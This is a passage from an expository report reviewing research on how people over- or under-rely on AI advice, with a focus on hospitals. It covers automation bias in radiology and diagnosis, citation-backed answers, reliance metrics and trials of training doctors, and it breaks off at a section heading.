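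Here B at least succeeds at some tasks that A fails. Vafa and colleagues show that the order can reverse even when one model gets everything right that the other does. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who has tried both might correctly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic and wrongly conclude that the second can do any mathematics. If the user then asked each model equal numbers of every kind of question they trusted it with, the first would get everything right and the second only two-thirds.

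The researchers ran an online survey to study how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic. Most random pairs of questions did not change anyone's estimate, since few people think differently about a model's arithmetic after seeing it answer a question about a sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's beliefs, and collected 18,972 examples.

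People generalised in fairly regular ways. BERT predicted whether a belief would change with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the model had got the earlier question right. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. On average, BERT predicted a 46% chance that people would change their minds after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

### Do more capable models mislead people more?

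Vafa and colleagues then compared the beliefs that BERT predicted with the actual answers of eight models. Each question scored *b*, the person's belief that the model would answer correctly, if the model was right, and *α*(1 − *b*) if it was wrong. A larger *α* puts more weight on doubting wrong answers. Each *α* corresponds to a person who delegates only when their confidence is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). The table shows the scores of four of the models, scaled between 0 and 1.

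| Model | 50% confidence needed | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at 50% and 90% but worst at 99%. The researchers conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, a more capable model can do worse on the tasks people choose to give it, because its successes make people overconfident.

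The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at 99% is only 0.013, and each score comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so some of it may be chance. At 99%, the score also gives a wrong answer 99 times the weight of a right one (*α* = 99). If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, the 20 wrong answers carry about 96% of the total weight. The score therefore almost entirely measures how much people doubt the wrong answers, and a model gets hardly any credit for having fewer of them. The results suggest that people recognise GPT-4's errors slightly less well than Alpaca's, but they don't show that a hospital would suffer more errors with GPT-4, which makes far fewer.

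*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that people assume the same tasks will be difficult for a language model as for a person. The mistake is easy to make, because a person who can do the harder task can nearly always do the easier one. But Llama-2 answered an economics question correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic, and it tracked players swapping positions in a football match but failed on an almost identical problem. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes models that can define a concept such as metaphor but can't reliably recognise examples of it.

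*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which management consultants used GPT-4. The AI improved their performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. The consultants evidently couldn't always tell which tasks it would help with.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are put off AI more by errors on easy tasks than by errors on hard ones. The 577 participants could use AI to make diagrams, and the researchers planted errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the AI's work, on either easier or harder diagrams. People used the AI less after seeing more errors, but errors on easy diagrams didn't reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This contrasts with examples from the Vafa survey, where a model's failure on a basic question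 about colour made people doubt its chemistry, though the survey asked about beliefs and this experiment observed use. A hospital should probably not rely on an obvious error in one discharge letter to make doctors read the next one more carefully.

### The model's confidence and the reader's

People also judge a model one answer at a time, by how the answer reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of confidence in the same answers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to possible responses, which users don't normally see. They measured readers' confidence by showing people questions with the model's answers and explanations, and asking how likely each answer was to be right. Across the main experiments, 301 people each judged 40 answers. The table gives the AUROC,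 which measures how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did little better than guessing, while the models' probabilities contained a fairly good signal that the readers didn't receive. Steyvers and colleagues call this the *discrimination gap*. They also found a *calibration gap*, meaning that readers' confidence matched actual accuracy much less closely than the models' confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers were overconfident.

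The study's design may partly explain the overconfidence. The researchers chose questions that covered the range of the models' confidence fairly evenly, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. A reader who expected the models to do as well as they usually do would have looked overconfident. The discrimination gap is harder to explain this way, because a reader who expects too much of every answer can still rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

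In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". A hospital that asks its model to justify every recommendation at length may therefore make doctors trust the model more without helping them find its mistakes.

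Readers responded sensibly to expressions of doubt. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. But this was a reanalysis of existing responses, and no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. The matched wording also didn't make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most of them lacked specialist knowledge, so they could learn that an answer was doubtful but still not know a better one. The warning would be more useful to a doctor with the patient's record open.

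### Misjudged time savings

Deployers also need to know whether a system saves the time they bought it to save. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (*The efficiency-gain illusion*, 2026) ran three experiments with 2,691 people on short tasks, such as adding two numbers, finding a spelling mistake or summarising a paragraph. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another did them while a hidden timer ran.

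| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saving | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but thought the AI would be twice as fast as it was. A manager who relied on their forecasts would expect the AI to save an hour and a half over 100 such tasks. The measured saving was 7.5 seconds per task, or about 12 minutes in total, and could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, using the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than working alone. People using the chatbot spent most of their time writing the prompt and reading the reply.

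A similar experiment by the same group, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), suggests one reason for the mistake. AI made the tasks feel easier even when it didn't make them quicker, and people may mistake less effort for less time. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks. But on a logic puzzle, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes and took nearly two minutes longer with it, because the chatbot's answers were long and hard to follow.

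All these tasks were short, and the chatbot ran GPT-4o. Drafting a discharge letter takes longer, and a current model might well save a doctor a lot of time on it. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which AI slowed professional software developers by 19%, although they had expected it to speed them up. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, but the developers' mistaken expectation is still a reason for a hospital to time the work before it changes staffing.

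People also underestimated how often they would use AI. One group, asked how they would prefer to do each task, chose AI for 33% of them. Another group, given access to a chatbot, used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the chatbot sat directly below the answer box and a single prompt counted as use, even if someone was only curious or checking an answer. Still, a hospital that wants to know how much its staff use AI would learn more from usage logs than from asking them.

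### Newer models and more experience

Few of these findings come from models that a hospital would choose today. GPT-4 was the most capable model in the Vafa study, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with a model released in 2026. The work on error patterns has had little follow-up either. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) noted, seven years after the Marvin experiments, that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI errors. Popowski's results do support the finding that people learn simple patterns best.

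*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) retested the model's side of the confidence gap by asking models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Most models predicted better than chance which tasks they would pass. Anthropic's Claude models became less overconfident with each generation, while the GPT and Llama models showed no trend. The Claude trend is consistent with the better calibration that Rabanser and colleagues found in newer agents. It is still unknown whether people can spot a 2026 model's errors from its explanations. The errors are rarer, but those that remain may be more convincing.

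Practice often corrected the mistakes of Marvin's players, but other results are less encouraging. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they didn't, and never fully learned its particular strengths and weaknesses. In the last of the three experiments by Yu and colleagues, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, though it was faster on these tasks. This was a single session, so it can't show what months of use would do. But in the group's other experiment, frequent AI users misjudged the time savings by as much as people who rarely used it.

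Feedback probably explains the difference. Marvin's players found out after every round whether they had been right, and lost money if they were wrong. Yu's participants never saw the timer, so they had no way to correct their impressions.

Nurses on a hospital ward get good feedback about false alarms, because when they answer one they soon find that the patient is no worse, but they get poor feedback about misses. In the earlier example, a tool catches 50% of deteriorating patients on beta blockers and 94% of the others, and one deteriorating patient in ten takes beta blockers. Of 1,000 patients on the general wards, 20 deteriorate. Two of them take beta blockers, and the tool misses one. It also misses about one of the other 18. A nurse who looked after all 1,000 would see two misses with nothing obvious in common, and couldn't detect the pattern however closely she paid attention. The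 hospital's records for 50,000 patients would contain about 100 misses, half of them among the tenth of deteriorating patients who take beta blockers, and an analyst who was asked to look for the pattern could find it in an afternoon.

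## Experiments on how people respond to wrong AI advice

A nurse who can't predict which patients an AI tool will misjudge might still recognise a mistake when she sees one. Hospitals that leave the final decision to a person depend on that person to catch the tool's mistakes. Researchers test whether people do this by giving them advice the researchers know is wrong and counting how many follow it.

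### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated output without checking it enough. It leads to two kinds of error. People make a *commission error* when they act on wrong advice, such as treating a patient for an illness that the software wrongly suggested. They make an *omission error* when they fail to act because the software gave no warning, such as when a nurse walks past a deteriorating patient whose alarm has not sounded.

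Researchers first described the problem in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed it largely to divided attention, because people doing several tasks at once watch an automated system less closely. They concluded that it affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. If they are right, making overseers aware of the tendency, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act intends, will achieve little on a busy ward.

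An eye-tracking study described by Sánchez supports their account. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. With the AI, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the true drop could be much smaller. But omission errors are the main danger with our hospital's deterioration tool, since nurses soon discover a false alarm.

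### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a category they believed an AI system had suggested. The suggested category was right for all of the first ten mammograms but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

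| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the 12 mammograms where the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got two or three right and very experienced ones got five or six. The inexperienced group had some reason to defer to the AI. They typically rated its accuracy at nine out of ten and their own skill at two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

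The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI system. They made 30% of the last 40 wrong, which Sánchez notes is far more than in clinical use. No patient depended on the readings. The radiologists might have been more careful at work, or less careful with a system that was nearly always right.

The study also didn't measure how well the radiologists read the same mammograms without any suggestions, so we can't tell how much of the 60-point gap came from wrong suggestions lowering their accuracy. If the inexperienced group would have got 60% right alone, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. They would have averaged 62% over all 40 mammograms, slightly better than without the AI, even though it was wrong almost a third of the time.

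Two later studies fill some of these gaps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. In 30 readings of these scans, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 19 times without AI but only seven times with it. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

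In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) made two versions of each of 15 invented breast cases, one with a sound estimate of the cancer risk and one with a wrong estimate. Twenty trainee radiologists each saw one version of every case, so the wrong estimates did not fall on harder cases. Junior trainees recommended the right management 77.3% of the time with a sound estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. Senior trainees were barely affected, recommending it 90.7% of the time with a sound estimate and 89.3% with a wrong one. The wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the trainees read written descriptions instead of images, so a senior trainee could probably tell that something was wrong. Experience may protect people less from subtler errors.

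The choice of participants also affects the results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The survey suggests that people often follow bad advice in experiments because they have no reason to check it. This can't be the whole explanation, since Dratsch's radiologists followed bad advice on a familiar professional task.

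People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases. A hospital might therefore do no better if it replaced its AI tool with a confident but mistaken consultant. But an AI tool can give the same wrong advice on every ward, and so reach more people than a consultant who advises a few colleagues.

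### Biased models and explanations that didn't help

Developers often add explanations to a system's output so that users can spot bad reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect doctors from a systematically biased model, which repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

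Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above their baseline without AI when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and 11.3 points below it when they saw biased predictions. Explanations did not reduce the harm from the biased predictions. This experiment is stronger evidence than the mammography study because it had many more participants and a baseline without AI. But the clinicians were reading case descriptions, so they couldn't examine the patient or order another test.

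Explanations may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the parts of the scan behind its prediction. The last increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

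Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A doctor can quickly check a spot the software has marked on a scan. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis, so a hurried doctor gains little from an explanation. No study has tested this directly, but it fits the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them find errors.

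Showing more of a system's work can increase trust without preventing people from accepting its wrong answers. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians compared AI answers to 315 clinical cases. In 84% of cases, they preferred the reasoning of a system that visibly consulted guidelines and other tools, but they still ranked some of its wrong answers highest. The physicians were not treating patients, so the experiment measured what they said they would rely on.

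### When advice comes with citations

A citation should be easier to check than an explanation, because the doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well this works. The group, based mainly at the German Cancer Research Center in Heidelberg, built CORA, a system that searches medical texts and answers questions with links to the passages it used. In the experiment, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a clinic could host on its own computers.

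Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease, making 736 decisions in all. Each question had three steps:

1. The doctor chose an answer without help.
2. The doctor saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and rated whether each passage supported the answer.
3. The doctor kept or changed the original answer.

The invitations didn't mention that CORA would sometimes be wrong, and the doctors never learned whether a particular answer was right.

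| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong at first | 110 | 105 | 215 |

The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% (521 of 736 answers) to 82.6% (608 of 736). Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. The doctors corrected almost five wrong answers for every right one they abandoned.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

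*Appropriate reliance* means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The overall accuracy figure combines the two, so Chanda and colleagues measured them separately, using an earlier framework by Schemmer and colleagues. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of good advice that people adopt when they had been wrong:

relative AI reliance = cases where the doctor switched to CORA's right answer ÷ cases where the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right = 110 ÷ 171 = 64.3%

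*Relative self-reliance* is the share of bad advice that people resist when they had been right:

relative self-reliance = cases where the doctor kept the right answer ÷ cases where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong = 31 ÷ 48 = 64.6%

An ideal user would score 100% on both measures. Someone who always copied CORA would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. The measures leave out cases where the doctor and CORA were both right at the start, because a doctor who keeps their answer in those cases may or may not be relying on CORA.

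The doctors scored about the same on both, so they were using some judgement. But they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA contradicted it. (The other six of the 23 harmful changes happened when CORA was right too, so its answer can't explain them.)

The results looked very different once the researchers took the doctors' ratings of the citations into account:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
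|---|---|---|
| Doctor adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The doctors almost always rejected a wrong answer when no citation seemed to support it, but when one did, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues think the problem is that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing that the answer is correct.

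Checking citations helped on average. Three doctors rated each of 192 questions, and the majority saw support for CORA's answer on 154. CORA got 143 of those right, but only 25 of the 38 without apparent support. Still, 11 of its 24 wrong answers passed the check, so a hospital that told its doctors to trust any answer with a good citation would miss nearly half the errors.

The results for wrong answers are based on only 23 decisions in one column and 25 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% runs from 17.2% to 52.6%, so the doctors' true rate of resistance could be anywhere from about a sixth to about a half. The difference between the columns is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its size is very uncertain.

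The study also didn't randomly assign which citations would seem supportive, and a bigger sample wouldn't fix that. The doctors rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer and then decided whether to change their own. A doctor who was already leaning toward CORA's answer might have rated the passage as more supportive, despite instructions to judge it separately. In that case, the change of mind would explain the rating, not the reverse. The wrong answers with plausible citations may also have come from questions where the doctors were less sure to begin with.

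An experiment could settle this by giving some doctors a wrong answer with a plausible citation and others the same wrong answer with an irrelevant citation or none. Chanda and colleagues recommend something similar. Their study had no version of CORA without citations, so it can't show how much the citations contributed to the gain in accuracy either. Some of the gain might come from doctors thinking about the question twice, though in the 44 cases where the doctor and CORA were both wrong at first, no doctor reached the right answer.

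### Effort, rewards and saying "I don't know"

If people follow wrong advice because checking is hard work, a deployer might try to change the work or the reward. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tried both with 2,784 online participants. Each participant judged whether an AI had extracted the right greenhouse gas emissions figure from each of ten tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves and put errors in some of them.

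Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. As expected, they accepted more wrong figures than the other participants did. But they also rejected fewer correct ones, and were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%). This difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. A hospital that makes doctors justify every override in writing should therefore expect fewer overrides, both good and bad.

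A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference, but the kind of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. More effort won't help people spot the second kind of error if they don't know those rules.

Beck and colleagues had also surveyed some of the participants about AI a week earlier. Those sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. This is only a correlation, and the result depends on how often the AI is wrong. Four of the seven scored answers contained an error, which favours sceptics. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, sceptics might do worse than people who trust it.

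Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, let participants decline to answer any question, which most of these experiments don't allow. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon. They chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so nobody could defend following it as sensible delegation.

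In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could ask it. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across the experiments without money at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the answers right and people without it got 27.5%, so some of those with AI must have abandoned answers they would otherwise have got right. Confidence averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without in the one experiment that measured it.

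In the third experiment, putting money at stake helped a little. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Of these, participants without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, losing about 3 cents on average over the six questions. Those with AI declined 8%, got 16% right and lost about 36 cents. People with money at stake asked the AI less often and were more likely to be right than people with none at stake, but those with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

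These incentives may have worked better than the bonus in Beck's experiment because each answer had a consequence. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite research from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people relied less on faulty automation when they were accountable for their accuracy. This gives some support to the view that accountability changes behaviour and isn't just a way of assigning blame afterwards.

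Film trivia is very different from medicine, and Marcoccia and colleagues haven't tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. But saying "I don't know" matters in a hospital, where a nurse who isn't sure can call a doctor. If an AI answer makes her feel sure, she may not call.

### When reliance raises average accuracy

A defender of AI advice can accept all these findings and still argue that people make fewer mistakes overall with it. The doctors using CORA made 110 good changes and 23 harmful ones. Withholding the tool to prevent the harmful changes would have done more harm than good.

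The two measures of reliance make this argument more precise. Leaving aside the six harmful changes that CORA's answer can't explain, the net gain is:

(cases where only the AI is right × relative AI reliance) − (cases where only the person is right × (1 − relative self-reliance))

For CORA this is 171 × 0.643 − 48 × 0.354, or 110 − 17 = 93 more right answers. At the doctors' rates of reliance, an AI would improve average accuracy if it was right in more than about 36% of the cases where only the AI or only the doctor was right. CORA was right in 171 of 219 such cases, or 78%. So even a fairly poor adviser can help on average, provided that people resist some of its mistakes.

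The best evidence for the reply comes from real screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two readers. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that emerged between screenings were no more common with AI. Some of the radiologists must have been prone to automation bias, but the programme still found more cancers. A hospital deciding whether to use such a system should give this trial much more weight than the mammography experiment with 27 readers, though the trial tested only one system in one country.

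The average also hides the cost of advice that people wrongly reject. CORA itself was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so the doctors would have done better by copying it every time:

| | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Doctors with CORA | 608 | 82.6% |
| CORA alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Choosing correctly whenever the two differed | 692 | 94.0% |

The table is weaker evidence for removing the doctors than it appears, because the researchers used only questions for which CORA rated its evidence as sufficient, fewer than half of those available. The last row is also a reason to keep the doctors, because in 48 cases they had knowledge that CORA lacked. A hospital would gain most by teaching them to tell when CORA was right, but no one knows how to do that.

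The argument that a model helps on average is weakest when its errors fall on one group. Suppose a diagnostic model works well for 900 patients but is biased against another 100, and clinicians' accuracy changes as much as it did in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. The first group would get about 40 more correct diagnoses than without the model, and the second about 11 fewer. The hospital's average would improve even though the second group was worse off. Errors also differ in how much harm they do. If a missed cancer counts the same as an unnecessary scan, average accuracy can rise while patients do worse.

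A hospital can cite the tool's good average results to justify buying it, but when a forum asks about one patient, a doctor can't use them to justify abandoning a correct diagnosis. Sánchez reports that the ethicist Daniel Sokol advises clinicians to have a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than that the system produced it, and to record that reason.

### What a deployer needs to know about its staff

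The danger from a tool's errors can depend on which staff use it. If a tool gives 50 wrong risk estimates in a year, junior trainees like those in the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues would mishandle about 27 of the cases, and senior trainees about five. The provider can measure how often its tool is wrong, but it can't know which staff will be on duty when an error occurs.

A hospital therefore needs to know how well its staff do without the tool, how often they follow its correct advice and how often they reject its wrong advice. It needs separate figures for junior and senior staff, and for the patients whose cases the tool handles worst. If the tool is an alarm, the hospital also needs to know whether nurses catch fewer deteriorating patients when it doesn't go off than they did before the hospital bought it.

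These figures are hard to get from ordinary records, which show what a doctor decided but usually not what she thought before she saw the advice. Chanda and colleagues could calculate both measures only because every doctor had to answer first. Wrong advice is also rare when a tool is good. Only 48 of their 736 decisions involved a doctor who was right at first and then received wrong advice. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases and the staff would have been right in half of those, a hospital would need almost 5,000 decisions to collect 48 such cases.

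## Trials of training in the use of AI

A hospital that finds its doctors following wrong advice from an AI system will probably send them on a course. The course could explain how AI works, for example that a language model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. It could describe how a particular system fails, for example that a tool for detecting deterioration misses half the deteriorating patients on beta blockers. Or it could give doctors practice in checking answers, for example by comparing each drug in a draft discharge letter with the prescription chart. General lessons are the easiest to buy because the same course suits every employer, and a hospital might be tempted to rely mostly on them to meet the EU's requirement to support AI literacy.

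To find out whether a course works, researchers need to give it to a randomly chosen group and compare how people with and without it handle right and wrong AI advice. In the main trials with doctors, everyone got the course. Most experiments in which researchers withheld a lesson from some people used online volunteers.

### Trained doctors and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's group in Lahore, which tested 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions. They could consult their usual sources and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

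The researchers randomly split the doctors into two groups of 22. One group got ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

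| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Right leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation hurt the performance of a doctor who read it. If the errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others lost nothing, the loss in those three cases was about 40 points among those who consulted it.

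### What the missing groups would have shown

The trial can't show whether the course worked, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points to the same errors, the course prevented almost half the damage. If they would have lost 14, as the trained doctors did, it had no effect. If they would have lost only eight, it made doctors more gullible, perhaps by making them more comfortable with the software. The trial does show that doctors who have taken a fairly long course remain vulnerable to such errors, so a hospital can't treat attendance as proof that its staff will catch them.

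Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object instead that the trial shows the effect of any false information, not of automation in particular. A doctor who reads a mistaken laboratory result will also diagnose worse, and nobody would call that automation bias. The researchers had decided in advance to interpret the gap in scores as automation bias, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?*, but no group received the same wrong recommendations from a human colleague.

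Other evidence supports the objection. In the experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors' accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the wrong advice came from an AI or a human expert. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that American military cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI.

The objection makes little difference to the hospital's responsibility, since the hospital supplied the false information either way. It matters more for course design. If doctors treat a model's mistakes the same way they treat a person's, practice in checking claims from any source may do more good than explaining how language models work.

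The trial also lacked a group without AI. The doctors in the comparison group had correct advice in all six cases, so some of the 14-point difference may come from help that the other group didn't get, rather than from harm caused by misleading advice. An earlier trial from Lahore suggests that the help could be large. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians trained in the use of language models worked with conventional resources, either alone or alongside a model. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. Both groups took about the same time per case.

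If doctors in the planted-error trial would also have scored about 43% alone, those who received AI advice with errors in half their cases still did far better than they would have without AI. But the two trials aren't closely comparable, because doctors with unaltered advice scored 71.4% in one and 84.9% in the other, which suggests that the cases or the marking probably differed in difficulty.

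The 60-doctor trial can't show what training contributes either, because everyone in it had been trained. Comparing its results with those of *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which tested physicians' use of a language model, wouldn't help, because the trials also differed in their doctors and setting. But the 60-doctor trial does reveal a second weakness that remained after training. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so trained doctors still didn't get the full benefit of its good advice.

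### Telling doctors which answer to doubt

Qazi's group then tried to help trained doctors at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 of them six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Every doctor had already learned about such errors in general, so any gain had to come from something other than that training.

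One group of doctors saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, and a red, amber or green rating for each case. The researchers averaged the judgements of three language models from different families to produce these ratings. The second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The result suggests that people who know that a model makes mistakes can still benefit from help in finding a particular one. However, the interval is wide, and the trial tested both cues together, so the benchmark figure may have contributed nothing. A hospital that copied the idea would also face a new risk, because if all three rating models shared ChatGPT's mistake, the light would be green and a doctor might check less carefully than with no light.

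### Whether people who know more about AI use it better

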